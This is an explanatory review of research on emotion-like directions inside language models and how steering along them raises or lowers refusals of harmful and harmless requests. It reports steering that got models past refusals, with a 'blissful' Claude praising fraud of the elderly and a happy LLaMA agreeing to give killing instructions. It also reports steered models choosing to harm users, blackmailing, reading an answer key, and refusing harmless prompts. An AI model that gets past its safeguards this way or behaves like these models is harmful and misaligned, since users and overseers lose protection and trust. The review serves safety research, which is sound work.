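A negative emotion reading taken while a model processes a request could reflect the user's distress, a dangerous situation or the grave tone of the coming reply. One of the team's examples separates the first two. A user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. Changing the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, a life-threatening amount, raised the "terrified" vector in late layers, even though the user's cheerful wording stayed the same. The early layers showed no clear difference. The model had evidently combined the number with its context and represented a danger that the user had not expressed.

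The vectors are also local, tracking the emotion most relevant to the current phrase and the words about to follow rather than a character's lasting mood. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a representation of lasting mood by training a classifier on dialogues in which characters hid their feelings or talked about something else. The classifier did well on held-out dialogues of the same kind, but in ordinary documents it responded most to passages with little discernible emotion, so the researchers doubted they had found one.

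Claude has separate directions for the speaker's emotion and the other party's emotion. The team generated dialogues between a person and an AI, choosing each one's emotion independently, then built one set of vectors for the emotion of whoever was speaking and another for the emotion of the other party. For a given emotion, the two vectors were nearly at right angles. Similar directions appeared when the team renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2", so neither set was specific to the assistant. The original story vectors were closer to the set for the current speaker, so on the assistant's own words they should mostly reflect the emotion the assistant is expressing.

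The third possibility, the emotion of the coming reply, appears just before the reply starts. The team wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion differs from the one that suits the reply. In one, the user has had sharp chest pains for weeks and is sure they're nothing to worry about. Emotion readings at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply, predicted the readings over the next 20 tokens with r = 0.87, compared with r = 0.59 for readings at the punctuation that ended the user's message. The reading for the "loving" vector rose between these two points for every prompt.

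The refusal direction is also extracted just before the reply, and the harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction. If open models work like Claude here, an emotion's overlap with the refusal direction may only reflect the tone of the coming refusal. Overlap with the harmfulness direction would be better evidence that emotion helps a model recognize danger.

### Anger during refusals

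Sofroniew and colleagues measured the vectors' activation on more than 6,000 transcripts of model evaluations. For each vector, they examined the 50 transcripts with the highest average activation on the assistant's side. In one of these transcripts for the "angry" vector, a user described a mobile game whose young, lower-income players spent heavily on chance-based features, and asked how to maximize their engagement. The vector was active throughout the model's reasoning, in which the model identified the players as vulnerable and listed how the features could exploit them. Activation was somewhat lower when the model refused, and much lower when it offered to help with something else.

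That timing connects the anger more with the model's account of the harm than with the refusal itself. The team found a similar case in transcripts from reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards. In that case, the "angry" vector was active when the model refused to design features that would exploit children's brain development and create addiction.

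These examples show only a correlation. The team found them by searching for transcripts where the vector was most active, so they can't show how often Claude refuses without anger, or how often anger is high when it complies. Most of the strong activations in the training transcripts came from roleplay with an intended emotion or from emotional material the model was reading. A sentence about exploiting vulnerable people might activate the vector just as much in a newspaper article. A stronger test would compare refused and answered requests on the same subjects, then ablate the anger vector to see whether the refusals stop.

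### Preferences for harmless and harmful tasks

Sofroniew and colleagues studied preferences more systematically. They wrote 64 activities, eight of them unsafe, and had Claude choose between every pair. They used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. They also asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured the emotion vectors on the words describing it.

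| Activity | Elo score | "Blissful" activation | "Hostile" activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be trusted with something important | 2465 | 0.009 | −0.001 |
| Format data into tables | 1374 | 0.008 | −0.009 |
| Work on something boring | 1159 | 0.023 | −0.024 |
| Be treated purely as a tool | 984 | −0.006 | 0.011 |
| Help defraud elderly people of their savings | 583 | −0.009 | 0.022 |
| Help plan a terrorist attack | 568 | −0.006 | 0.005 |

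Across all 64 activities, "blissful" activation correlated with the score at r = 0.71 and "hostile" activation at r = −0.74. All eight unsafe activities had positive "hostile" and negative "blissful" activation. But "hostile" activation doesn't identify what Claude would refuse to do, since it was higher for being treated as a tool than for planning a terrorist attack. The activations may also reflect hostile words in the descriptions, such as "stalk" and "harass".

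Steering with the emotion vectors changed the model's preferences. The team added the vectors to the words describing half of the activities, at a strength of 0.5 times the average length of an activation. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen half the time would then be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 vectors, the size of the steering effect closely followed each vector's original correlation with preference (r = 0.85).

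However, this experiment measured preferences, not refusals. The researchers started the model's answer with an opening bracket and compared the probabilities of "A" and "B", so the model could not decline both. The effects are also small compared with the 1,882-point gap between the scores for being trusted and defrauding the elderly.

In a small demonstration from the same study, Claude declined a request to describe what it's like to help someone defraud elderly people. With the "blissful" vector at a strength of 0.1, it still declined and offered to discuss protecting seniors from scams. At 0.3 it agreed and called the fraud "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5 its answer no longer mentioned fraud. With the "hostile" vector at 0.3, it still declined and added a warning about prosecution, and at 0.5 it produced a stream of insults.

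The cheerful answer went on to talk about bringing joy to seniors, which suggests that the steering changed how the model interpreted the activity. If so, the model failed to recognize the fraud rather than knowingly agreeing to it. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that strong steering may confuse the model or degrade its perception of the input. This result comes from one prompt, and the steering strength of 0.3 is six times what was enough to change the blackmail rate.

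### A gloomier and calmer assistant

Post-training also changed how active emotion vectors were in Claude. Sofroniew and colleagues measured the same vectors before and after post-training, at the colon before the model's reply. The prompts included neutral questions and more difficult messages, such as extravagant praise or a question about being shut down. Activation rose for vectors such as "brooding", "reflective", "vulnerable", "gloomy" and "sad". It fell for "playful", "exuberant" and "enthusiastic", as it did for "spiteful" and "obstinate". Overall, activation shifted toward emotions with lower valence and arousal.

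Two findings hint at a link between emotion and refusal. Sun and colleagues found that pushing Llama toward calm makes it refuse more. Claude's preferences before and after post-training were also highly correlated, except on unsafe and misaligned activities, which the post-trained model consistently preferred less.

But the emotional changes on neutral prompts correlated with those on difficult ones at r = 0.90, though the changes on difficult prompts were somewhat larger. Most of the shift therefore looks like a general change in tone rather than one specific to requests that a model should refuse. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that training may have pushed the assistant away from both sycophantic enthusiasm and defensive hostility. The same training could have produced more refusals and a gloomier tone without making either depend on the other. The comparison also assumes that each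 vector represents the same emotion before and after post-training.

### Do valence directions measure valence?

A direction that separates pleasant from unpleasant text may also encode other differences between them. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, used Reddit comments that people had labelled with emotions instead of stories written by a model. They asked Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B to name the emotion in each comment, then trained classifiers on the models' activations to distinguish pairs of emotions. They treated two emotions as far apart if a classifier could separate them easily.

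They turned these distances into a two-dimensional map for each layer and compared it with human ratings of valence and arousal. The match was better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32, and later in 34 of Llama-3-70B's 80. However, the maps use only the 14% to 21% of comments for which the models named the right emotion, so they may describe just the clearest cases.

The maps were roughly V-shaped, with neutral text at the point and pleasant and unpleasant emotions rising along the two arms, because strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant emotions both tend to be high in arousal. When a direction is computed as a difference in means, subtracting unpleasant text from pleasant text therefore cancels much of the arousal, while subtracting neutral text from unpleasant text leaves it in. The usual comparison of harmful and harmless requests resembles the second case,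 since everyday instructions are mostly neutral. A refusal direction could therefore contain arousal as well as valence simply because of the prompts used to compute it.

Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, tested whether what looks like valence in a model is really topic. The prompts kept the subject fixed and changed the outcome: a user was accepted to a PhD programme, was rejected from it, or just received an email about it. In three small models, good news shifted the next word toward terms such as "congratulations" and bad news shifted it the other way in 69% to 85% of cases. Topic alone can't cause that reversal. But the score measures how the reply will open, not how the model represents the news. The words counted as negative include "sorry", which also opens many refusals.

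Venkatesh also copied activations from the emotional prompts into the neutral one, one layer at a time, to see where the outcome mattered most. The effect of bad news peaked 14% to 27% of the way through the network, and the effect of good news peaked at 53% to 66%. If larger models share this pattern, a valence direction from a single middle layer could capture pleasant content better than unpleasant content.

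### The same outcome with a different history

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, asked whether a valence direction gives the same reading when the outcome is the same. Models moved through a text maze where an unavoidable wind carried them to a tile worth either plus or minus 15 points. In some runs, a message three steps earlier announced where the wind would take them. The team computed the direction by subtracting average activations for bad outcomes from those for good ones. They then measured how well it separated the two in new mazes using AUROC, the chance that a random good outcome gets a higher reading than a random bad one. Guessing scores 0.5.

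The direction carried over well between wordings. If the team built it from runs that reported the result as a number, it kept at least 87% of its above-chance accuracy on runs that reported the result in a sentence. It carried over poorly between histories. In Qwen3-4B, a direction from announced outcomes scored 0.830 on other announced outcomes but only 0.580 on unannounced ones, even though the model had received the same numerical result in both cases. The share of above-chance accuracy that survived was

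(0.580 − 0.5) / (0.830 − 0.5) = 0.24

In the other models, between 30% and 55% survived. Swapping the good and bad announcements in Qwen3-4B's transcripts also reversed the readings after the event. The direction responds to both what happened and what the model had been told to expect.

Li and colleagues also found that a direction can steer a model without contributing much to its normal behaviour. Adding the direction at its natural strength changed 3.8% of Qwen3-4B's moves, compared with at most 1% for random directions. But removing it barely reduced the normal difference between the model's moves after good and bad announcements, from 0.313 to 0.303. The removal acted only on the current token, so the model may have recovered the information from earlier ones. After reinforcement learning in mazes, removing outcome directions at three layers reduced the difference by 19%, compared with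 2% before the training. Joad and colleagues found a similar gap between adding and removing refusal directions, so a test of emotion's role in refusal needs to both add and remove emotion directions.

### Valence that leaves no trace in the text

Steering a model toward positive or negative valence can affect a later choice even after the steering has stopped. In Berg and Kaiser (2026), *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, models wrote about two meaningless places with names such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", then chose one to continue in. The models wrote the text without steering. Berg and Kaiser then had them process it again, added a positive or negative valence vector only during the passages about one zone, and switched the steering off before the choice. Because the words were identical in every condition, any effect on the choice had to come through the intermediate results that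 a model stores for each token.

The more positive the push, the more the model favoured that zone. The effect was robust in five of seven open models, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B. In those five models, random directions and directions for other contrasts, such as indoor and outdoor or fast and slow, had much smaller effects. This makes it unlikely that an arbitrary disturbance of the same size would have produced the result.

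Berg and Kaiser conclude that the valence attaches mainly to the place rather than to the model. When they rewrote the passages so that someone named Maya visited the zones, steering during her visits moved the model's own choice about as much as steering during its own visits. In a related experiment, steering also changed the model's prediction for Sam, who had never been to either zone. An unpleasant state could similarly attach to a request or its subject without making the assistant itself seem upset.

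One model, OLMo-2-32B, also had a tool that cleared an unexplained "adjustment" to its processing. It used the tool on about 35% of turns when the adjustment was a strong negative push, compared with about 7% for random directions and 4% to 5% for positive pushes. Berg and Kaiser stress that this doesn't show whether the model experiences anything.

The effect was nearly absent in OLMo's base model and grew mostly during direct preference optimization, a stage of post-training in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The valence direction hardly changed, so training seems to have connected an existing representation to the model's choices. Training could connect valence to refusal in the same way, but choosing between two zones is different from refusing a harmful request.

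## Does changing a model's emotional state change how often it refuses?

The earliest figures come from *Representation Engineering*, in which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) steered LLaMA-2-Chat-13B toward happiness or sadness and gave it 500 harmful instructions. The model complied with none of them when it was unsteered or steered toward sadness, and with all 500 when it was steered toward happiness.

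To find the emotion directions, the team had GPT-4 write more than 1,200 short scenarios addressed to "you". Each was meant to provoke happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise or disgust without words that revealed the emotion. The team ran the scenarios through the model, extracted a direction for each emotion, and added it at the layers where it identified the emotion well. When asked for instructions for killing someone, the model with happiness added began, "Oh my gosh, I am so thrilled to help you with that!" With another emotion added, the model neither complied with the request nor clearly refused it, but apologized and begged the user not to leave it alone.

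Zou and colleagues cite psychology research from 1979 to 1988 in which people complied with requests more readily in a good mood than in a bad one. They suggest that a model trained on human writing may absorb such tendencies. That is possible, but their experiment doesn't test it. Their table covers one old model at one steering strength. The sadness result is uninformative because the model already refused everything, so its compliance could not fall. The table also lacks a comparison with a random direction or a trait unrelated to mood. Such comparisons matter because Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, found that steering Llama-3.1-8B along traits such as self-awareness and power-seeking raised the average success rate of attacks from 1.5% to 12.5%.

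Happiness also differs from sadness in both valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is), so the 2023 experiment can't show which difference made the model comply. On scales from −1 to +1, Llama-3.1-8B rates joy at 0.90 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, and sadness at −0.80 and −0.60.

### Building separate axes for valence and arousal

Sun and colleagues designed their method to separate the two. They started with GoEmotions, a collection of 211,225 labelled text samples, and kept only those with exactly one label. They computed an emotion vector for each of 27 labels, relative to neutral text. They then asked the model to rate each emotion word for valence and arousal, using three differently worded prompts, and averaged the ratings.

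The next step was to connect the vectors to the ratings. The researchers subtracted the average of all 27 vectors from each one and used principal component analysis to find the main axes along which they still differed. Let Z hold each emotion's coordinates on these axes and y its valence ratings, centred on zero. Ridge regression finds the weights β that best convert coordinates into ratings:

β = the weights that minimize ‖Zβ − y‖² + λ‖β‖²

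The second term penalizes large weights, which limits overfitting when there are only 27 emotions to learn from. The valence axis is Uβ, rescaled to length one, where the columns of U are the principal axes. The team found the arousal axis in the same way, then adjusted the two axes to be perpendicular.

The first principal axis alone correlated with the valence ratings at r = 0.89, and the weighted combination reached 0.97. No single axis correlated with arousal above 0.54, though a combination reached 0.87.

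A harder test compared the axes with human ratings of 44,728 English words. Words' positions along the valence axis correlated with the ratings at up to r = 0.71, but their positions along the arousal axis reached only 0.23. Sun and colleagues argue that the arousal correlation was weaker because isolated words lack the context that arousal depends on. Their steering result supports this, since steering along the arousal axis made the model's writing more intense by 0.50 points on a five-point scale and hardly changed how pleasant it was.

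### Pushing a model toward calm or excitement

For the refusal tests, the team added each axis at every layer and every token. A separate classifier, WildGuard, labeled each answer as a refusal or not. The table gives refusal rates on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests.

| Model | Strength | Toward calm | No steering | Toward excitement | Broken output under the push toward excitement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
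| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.10 | 90.0% | 86.5% | 82.5% | Under 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.30 | 93.5% | 86.5% | 59.5% | Not reported |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | About 94% | 86.5% | About 5% | Between 29% and 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.0 | 97.0% | 89.5% | 67.0% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.0 | 95.5% | 89.5% | 67.0% | 0.5% |

At a strength of 0.10, Llama's scores in mathematics and instruction following stayed within one point of normal, so general damage is unlikely to explain the small changes in refusal at that strength. The much larger fall in refusals, to 59.5% at 0.30, is harder to judge because Sun and colleagues report broken output only up to 0.20, where it stayed below 2%. They also give no separate score for harmful content, so the fall isn't an attack success rate.

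At a steering strength of 0.45, refusals drop to about 5%. Incoherent outputs must explain part of that drop, but they can't explain all of it. Even if 71% of the outputs were incoherent and another 5% were refusals, at least 24% would be coherent answers that didn't refuse, compared with no more than 13.5% without steering.

Steering toward calm at the same strength raised refusals of harmless requests from 8% to 86% on XSTest and from 20% to 86% on OKTest, a similar set of safe questions. It also shrank the gap between refusal rates on harmful HarmBench requests and harmless XSTest ones from about 78 points to about 8. These high refusal rates are also doubtful, because if at least 29% of the outputs were broken and 86% were refusals, at least 15% must have counted as both, unless the team left broken outputs out of the refusal rate.

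Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rise and fall together, so steering along the arousal axis seems to change the model's general readiness to refuse. It may even change how readily the model goes along with the user on anything. On political questions, Llama agreed with the user's stated opinion 78% of the time without steering, 61% when steered toward calm at 0.30, and 84% when steered toward excitement.

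### How good are the controls?

Sun and colleagues used nine random directions as controls. Three lay in the plane formed by the valence and arousal axes, three were at right angles to it, and three were fully random. None of the nine changed the refusal rate much.

The flat result inside the plane is puzzling, because any direction there mixes valence and arousal, and if both axes change refusals, most mixtures should too. One possible explanation is that the team drew a new mixture at each layer, so the pushes cancelled out across layers. The other six directions are a fair check that a push of this size doesn't disrupt refusal by itself. But Sun and colleagues did not try random directions along the axes the model uses heavily, which is the stricter control Luo and colleagues used.

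Qwen3-14B is the best evidence that the effect is real. Its refusal rate ranged from 67.0% to 95.5%, and only 0.5% of the output was broken at either end. The effect is weaker than in Llama and needed about seven times the steering strength, though that difference may partly reflect the scale of the two models' activations. At a strength of 1.0, steering Qwen3-14B toward excitement lowered refusals by 10 points, while steering it toward calm changed them by half a point. In Qwen3-8B, broken output could account for most of the fall to 67.0%.

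### Is it arousal or valence that matters?

Arousal moved refusals in the same direction on all three tests, while valence had a clear effect on XSTest but a less consistent direction of effect on the other two. On XSTest, at a strength of 0.30, pushing the model toward unpleasantness raised refusals from 8% to 55%, and pushing it toward pleasantness lowered them to 2%. Pleasantness had seemed likely to matter before these results because harmful requests are unpleasant and the 2023 experiment used happiness.

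Some of that inconsistency may come from incoherent output. Steering Llama toward unpleasantness at a strength of 0.45 made 84% to 94% of its output abnormal. Similarly, in Choi and Weber's experiment, steering toward joy left the text fluent, but steering toward anger produced mostly garbled profanity. If unpleasant steering makes output incoherent at lower strengths than pleasant steering, valence will seem to affect refusal inconsistently even if its effect on coherent answers is consistent.

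It is also unclear whether the arousal axis affects refusal through arousal. In the team's measurements, a full-strength push toward pleasantness raised the intensity of the model's writing by 0.49 points, almost exactly as much as a push along the arousal axis. A push toward unpleasantness raised it by 0.22. If more intense writing weakened refusal, the push toward unpleasantness should have lowered refusals on XSTest, but it raised them. A full-strength push toward calm lowered intensity by only 0.16 points but raised XSTest refusals from 8% to 86%. The comparison is rough because the writing samples came from neutral prompts. Still, the arousal axis appears to affect refusal through something that has little to do with how intense the text sounds.

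The arousal label is also less secure because that axis may depend more on who rated the words. When Sun and colleagues replaced the model's own ratings with human ones, the new valence axis had a cosine above 0.90 with the old one at every layer. For arousal, the lower bound was only 0.65. Both versions of the arousal axis fit their ratings well, but the steering experiments used only the one based on the model's ratings. Repeating them with the other version would show whether the effect comes from arousal or from a quirk in how Llama rates 27 words.

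### Single emotions point the other way

Sun and colleagues also steered Llama with six emotion vectors, without splitting them into valence and arousal. All six raised refusals on HarmBench above the 86.5% baseline. These included joy, which should greatly reduce refusals if pleasantness and excitement both weaken refusal.

| Emotion added at a strength of 0.30 | Refusals on HarmBench |
|---|---|
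| Sadness | 98.5% |
| Disgust | 98.0% |
| Anger | 97.5% |
| Joy | 95.5% |
| Excitement | 93.8% |
| Fear | 92.5% |

Sun and colleagues note the reversed direction and attribute the size of each emotion's effect to its mix of valence and arousal. That explanation doesn't work for joy and excitement, which the model rates high on both.

A likelier explanation lies in how the team built the axes. Each emotion vector v can be split into two parts:

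v = m + d

Here m is the average of all 27 emotion vectors, and d is the rest of each vector, which distinguishes that emotion from the others. The team subtracted m before looking for the valence and arousal axes, so those axes come only from d. Adding the joy vector also adds m, which is roughly the difference between emotional and neutral text. If m makes Llama refuse more, every emotion could raise refusals, and joy's d would only reduce the increase. Steering with m alone would test this.

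The order of the six emotions fits valence better than arousal. Apart from fear, the unpleasant emotions raised refusals more than the pleasant ones did, and anger raised them about as much as sadness, even though anger is more intense. But the differences are small. The rates are mostly multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 prompts, so a gap of three points would be about six prompts.

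Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, got the opposite result for joy in the same model, Llama-3.1-8B. Steering it toward joy lowered its refusal rate and made jailbreaks more successful. Instructing it in the prompt to be joyful also weakened its safety, so the effect doesn't depend on a particular way of building a steering vector. Anger made the model easier to jailbreak too, but much less so than joy. This ranking fits the idea that pleasantness and intensity both weaken refusal, since joy has both and anger has only intensity.

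In one example, a user tells the model not to use the word "the" and asks where to find protected species for poaching. The unsteered and angry versions of the model refused. The joyful version complied, cheerfully listing mountain gorillas in the national parks of Rwanda and Uganda and humpback whales in Hawaii, among others, though this information would be of little use to a poacher.

Several differences between the two studies could explain the disagreement over joy. Banayeeanzade and colleagues got their best balance of emotion and text quality by steering at only two middle layers, while Sun and colleagues steered at every layer. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also excluded any method whose text scored below 4 out of 5 for fluency, and they warn that their automatic judges sometimes misread strongly emotional answers. One study tested jailbreaks and the other used HarmBench requests.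 In the demonstration by Sofroniew and colleagues, a "blissful" Claude agreed to describe defrauding the elderly, which suggests that joy weakens refusal, as does the 2023 experiment. On balance, the evidence favours that view, but how an experimenter builds and adds the vector can apparently reverse the result.

### Low moods without emotional text

All these vectors come from emotional writing, so they could encode its style or subject matter as well as emotion. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) avoided this problem in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* by training several models in a maze described in neutral terms. They extracted one vector from rewarded runs and another from punished runs. The punishment vector aligned with negative emotions, and steering with it outside the maze made the models refuse, express uncertainty and repeatedly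 backtrack. The reward vector had the opposite effects, and the results held across model families.

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to independently confirming that an unpleasant state can cause refusals. But the refusals that changed were of harmless prompts, and they changed along with the model's confidence. The punishment vector also promotes words about failure and impossibility. The model may therefore be refusing because it expects to fail, which Joad and colleagues found to be distinct from refusing on safety grounds.

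An unpleasant state doesn't always make a model more cautious. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, steered models along a direction that responds to harm aimed at the model itself, then let them choose between buttons. The steering raised the share of trials in which models chose to harm the user from 0–4% to 25–75%. Sadness and fear had far weaker effects. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the same steering left factual recall intact, so confusion is an unlikely cause. Choosing a harmful button isn't the same as answering a harmful request, but it does show that the steering made the models less cautious. Desperation similarly increased blackmail in Claude, so the particular emotion seems to matter more than whether it is pleasant.

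Steering can also produce stronger states than any that ordinary text produces. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg offered the model the buttons without steering, using 140 conversations in which a user insulted, dismissed or gaslit it. In 560 first choices, it never chose the purely harmful one. Jhaveri and colleagues did find an effect without steering. Rejecting the answers of Google's Gemma 3 27B made it more frustrated and more likely to break rules, and raised the rate at which it read an answer key by 38 percentage points.

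Sun and colleagues ran the closest test for refusal that doesn't use steering. Before each request, they put one of 15 gloomy statements, such as "Your career is completely ruined." Every statement moved the model's activations toward unpleasantness and calm, and the one with the largest shift increased refusals by 30%. This agrees with the steering results, although a model might also give a poor answer because it is responding to the bad news. *EmoRSS* reports that users' own distress also increases refusals of harmless requests. Because distress is unpleasant but far from calm, this result fits an effect of valence better than one of arousal.

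No other team seems to have repeated the arousal experiment. Other teams have either compared whole emotions or varied something close to valence.

### Where the refusal direction points

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the two axes overlap with the refusal direction. They computed that direction by the method of Arditi and colleagues and measured how far it extends along each axis. Its component was −0.058 along valence and −0.021 along arousal, so it leans slightly toward unpleasantness and calm. The signs match the steering results, but the components are tiny. Together they make up

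(−0.058)² + (−0.021)² ≈ 0.004

or 0.4% of the direction's squared length. The refusal direction is 86.5 degrees from the plane of the two axes, close to a right angle.

The valence component is 3.7 times the typical cosine for random directions. The arousal component is 1.3 times that typical value, which chance could easily produce. Even the valence figure may not be remarkable, because real activations are unevenly spread. When Zhong and Li compared a random direction with their refusal and persona directions in the same model, the cosines reached 0.042 in magnitude.

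Arousal changes refusals most consistently of the axes, yet it overlaps least with the refusal direction. Pushing the activation 10 units toward excitement moves it only 0.21 units away from refusal, about a ninth of the shift from an equal push along Zhong and Li's compliance vector. Subtracting the refusal direction itself reduces refusals far more. At a strength of 0.30, it cut Llama's refusals on HarmBench to 2.0%, compared with 59.5% for arousal.

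This is causal entanglement with almost no geometric entanglement. The push could still affect refusal through later layers, or through one of the other refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found, which this test doesn't cover. Sun and colleagues favour a simpler explanation, that the push changes how likely the model is to produce the words that usually open a refusal, such as "can't".

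## Is the link carried by the words of a refusal, such as apologies?

Sun and colleagues call their explanation of the steering results lexical mediation. Refusals and helpful replies open with different words, and these words lie in different parts of the plane formed by the valence and arousal axes. Steering the model along that plane makes some opening words more likely, and the rest of the reply follows from the opening.

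Refusals and compliant replies do open in sharply different ways. In Llama-3.1-8B, 83.4% of refusals begin with "I", compared with 4.6% of compliant replies, and "I can't" appears in 77.1% of refusals but in no compliant reply. Among compliant replies, 19.1% open with "Here" and 8.2% with "Yes". Sun and colleagues identified 21 "signature" tokens of this kind.

A word's position in the plane can matter because of how a model chooses its next token. Every token t has a fixed vector wₜ. Apart from a rescaling step, the model scores the token by how far the final activation h extends along that vector:

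score of t = h · wₜ

Adding s units of an emotion axis a to the activation changes the score by s (a · wₜ). If the vectors for refusal words point slightly toward calm, a push toward excitement lowers those words' scores without changing what the model has already computed about the request. The emotion would then act at the expression stage, after the model has detected the harm.

### The odds of the first word

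Sun and colleagues measured how arousal steering changes the first token of Llama's replies to HarmBench requests. The log-odds column compares refusal words with compliance words.

| Steering | Change in log-odds | Probability of a refusal word | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, 0.30 | +5.20 | 96.8% | 93.5% |
| Calm, 0.10 | +1.89 | 92.5% | 90.0% |
| None | 0 | 89.6% | 86.5% |
| Excitement, 0.10 | −2.18 | 86.0% | 82.5% |
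| Excitement, 0.30 | −5.63 | 65.4% | 59.5% |

The odds shift steadily, and the refusal rate stays between 2.5 and 6 points below the probability of a refusal word. This is the best evidence for the lexical account. But the table would look much the same if steering changed the model's decision and the words followed from it, because any decision to refuse first becomes visible in the first token.

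The team also applied the model's scoring step to earlier layers to see which words scored highest at each one. On harmful prompts, "cannot" and "unable" were among the top words by layer 18 of 32. Strong steering toward excitement brought "Here" to the top by layer 24. The shift begins well before the final layer, so steering could be changing the decision itself.

### Freezing the signature words

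To test whether the words cause refusals, Sun and colleagues recorded the scores of the 21 tokens at the first position of the reply. They then overwrote those tokens' scores with the recorded values at every later position, so the model could no longer adjust them as it wrote. For comparison, they did the same with 21 random tokens.

| Steering | No tokens frozen | Signature tokens frozen | Random tokens frozen |
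|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% refused | 26.0% | 86.5% |
| Calm, 0.10 | 90.0% refused | 44.0% | 90.0% |

Freezing these words makes normal refusal collapse, but the numbers don't support Sun and colleagues' claim that the steering effect collapses too. They base their conclusion that steering works through these words on both claims. Steering toward calm raised the refusal rate by 3.5 points when the words were free and by 18 points when they were frozen. Part of the difference could arise because the rate with the words free was already 86.5% before steering, which left little room to rise. But steering also increased the odds of refusing more with the freeze, multiplying them by 2.2, compared with 1.4 without it.

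One reason may be that freezing the scores doesn't block the effect of steering. If the team recorded the scores while steering was on, as the description suggests, the frozen values already included that effect. A cleaner test would steer the model while holding the 21 scores at their unsteered values. If refusals then stayed at 86.5%, the words would be carrying the effect.

The freeze also suppresses refusals for a reason that has little to do with mood. Replies often start with "I" but hardly ever with "can't", so "can't" has a low score at the first position. Holding it at that score throughout the reply makes it very hard for the model to write "I can't", even when it would otherwise refuse. Sun and colleagues don't report how many of the frozen replies were coherent or gave harmful help. Random tokens are also a weak control, because most would never appear in the reply anyway. Freezing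 21 common words such as "the" and "to" would show how much this kind of interference disrupts the text in general.

### Where the words lie in the emotion plane

The lexical account also requires refusal words and compliance words to differ in valence or arousal. According to Sun and colleagues, the refusal words average −0.011 on valence and −0.007 on arousal, and the compliance words average +0.012 on valence and about zero on arousal. The gap in valence is only about 0.02. If these figures are cosines, a single unrelated word would typically be 0.016 from zero by chance, though an average over several words should be closer.

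The direction of the gap matters more, and here the paper is inconsistent. It states that the difference between the two groups lies at 256°, on a circle where 180° is pure unpleasantness and 270° is pure calm. That would make the difference mostly one of arousal. But going from the compliance words to the refusal words, the reported averages give

valence: −0.011 − 0.012 = −0.023

arousal: −0.007 − 0 = −0.007

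which is an angle of about 197°, mostly unpleasantness. Rounding can't explain the discrepancy. To reach 256° with the same valence gap, the compliance words would have to average about +0.085 on arousal, and the paper puts them near zero.

Whether the lexical account explains the main result depends on which angle is right. At 256°, a push along the arousal axis should change the odds of these words about four times as much as an equal push along valence, which fits the finding that arousal controls refusal more consistently. At 197°, valence should have about 3.3 times the effect of arousal, so the account would predict the wrong axis. The small part of the refusal direction that lies in the plane points to about 200°, which is also mostly toward unpleasantness. Unless the averages are misprinted, the positions of the words don't explain why arousal controls refusal more consistently.

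The words also seem too close together on the arousal axis to explain the size of the effect. Steering at a strength of 0.30 at all 32 layers adds at most 9.6 units along that axis. With a gap of 0.007 between the words, this changes their relative scores by about 0.07, but the measured change in log-odds was 5.63, roughly 80 times as much. This calculation is rough because the model rescales the activation before scoring, and a few common words such as "I" may lie further out than the average. Still, most of the shift probably comes from what later layers compute after steering, rather than directly from the position of the words.

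Sun and colleagues looked for part of that computation in individual neurons. They ranked neurons in the second half of the network by how strongly each one promotes refusal words, and found that the top 50 tend to point toward unpleasantness and calm. Ablating those 50 cut refusals by about 2%, and ablating 500 cut them by about 5%, while ablating random neurons changed them by 0.5% either way. Any effect is notable given that 500 neurons are only about 0.2% of those in these layers, but this one is far smaller than the 27-point fall under steering. The team doesn't report whether arousal steering still works without these neurons, which would test the account more directly.

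The same steering also changed how often Llama agreed with users' opinions, and Sun and colleagues apply the lexical account to that result too. But those tests were multiple choice, and a model can pick the option that matches the user's view without writing "I can't" or "Here", so something other than these words probably contributes. Sun and colleagues say steering may also affect planning or attention in ways they didn't measure.

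### Does the opening settle the reply?

Even if a mood changes the first word of a reply, it will change the refusal rate only if that word largely decides the rest. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested this on a different kind of refusal. Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, factual questions, many about events after its training data ended. The model sometimes admitted that it didn't know, almost always with an opening like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", and sometimes made up an answer.

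Kazei found a direction that separates the two outcomes and pushed the activation along it once, just before the reply. On 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, a push slightly smaller than the activation made 97% of replies open with refusal vocabulary. Only 30% ended as refusals, and the others went on to give an answer. Supplying the opening words without changing the activation also led to refusals about a third of the time.

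Pushing the model away from refusal had a larger effect. On 30 questions that it normally declined, a strong push removed the usual opening every time. Only 17% of the replies were still refusals, and 77% were wrong answers. Removing the opening therefore ended most of this model's refusals, although adding it created few. If safety refusals behave the same way, a mood that makes "I can't" less likely could weaken refusal considerably, but a mood that makes it more likely would do less to make the model refuse harmless requests.

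Safety refusals may well differ, though, because "I can't" leaves little room for an answer, while "As of 2024" can begin a good one. Knowledge and safety refusals also look partly separate inside models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found directions specific to each, which affect the reason a model gives for refusing. Kazei did not test whether the direction in Qwen3-1.7B matches the one for harmful requests.

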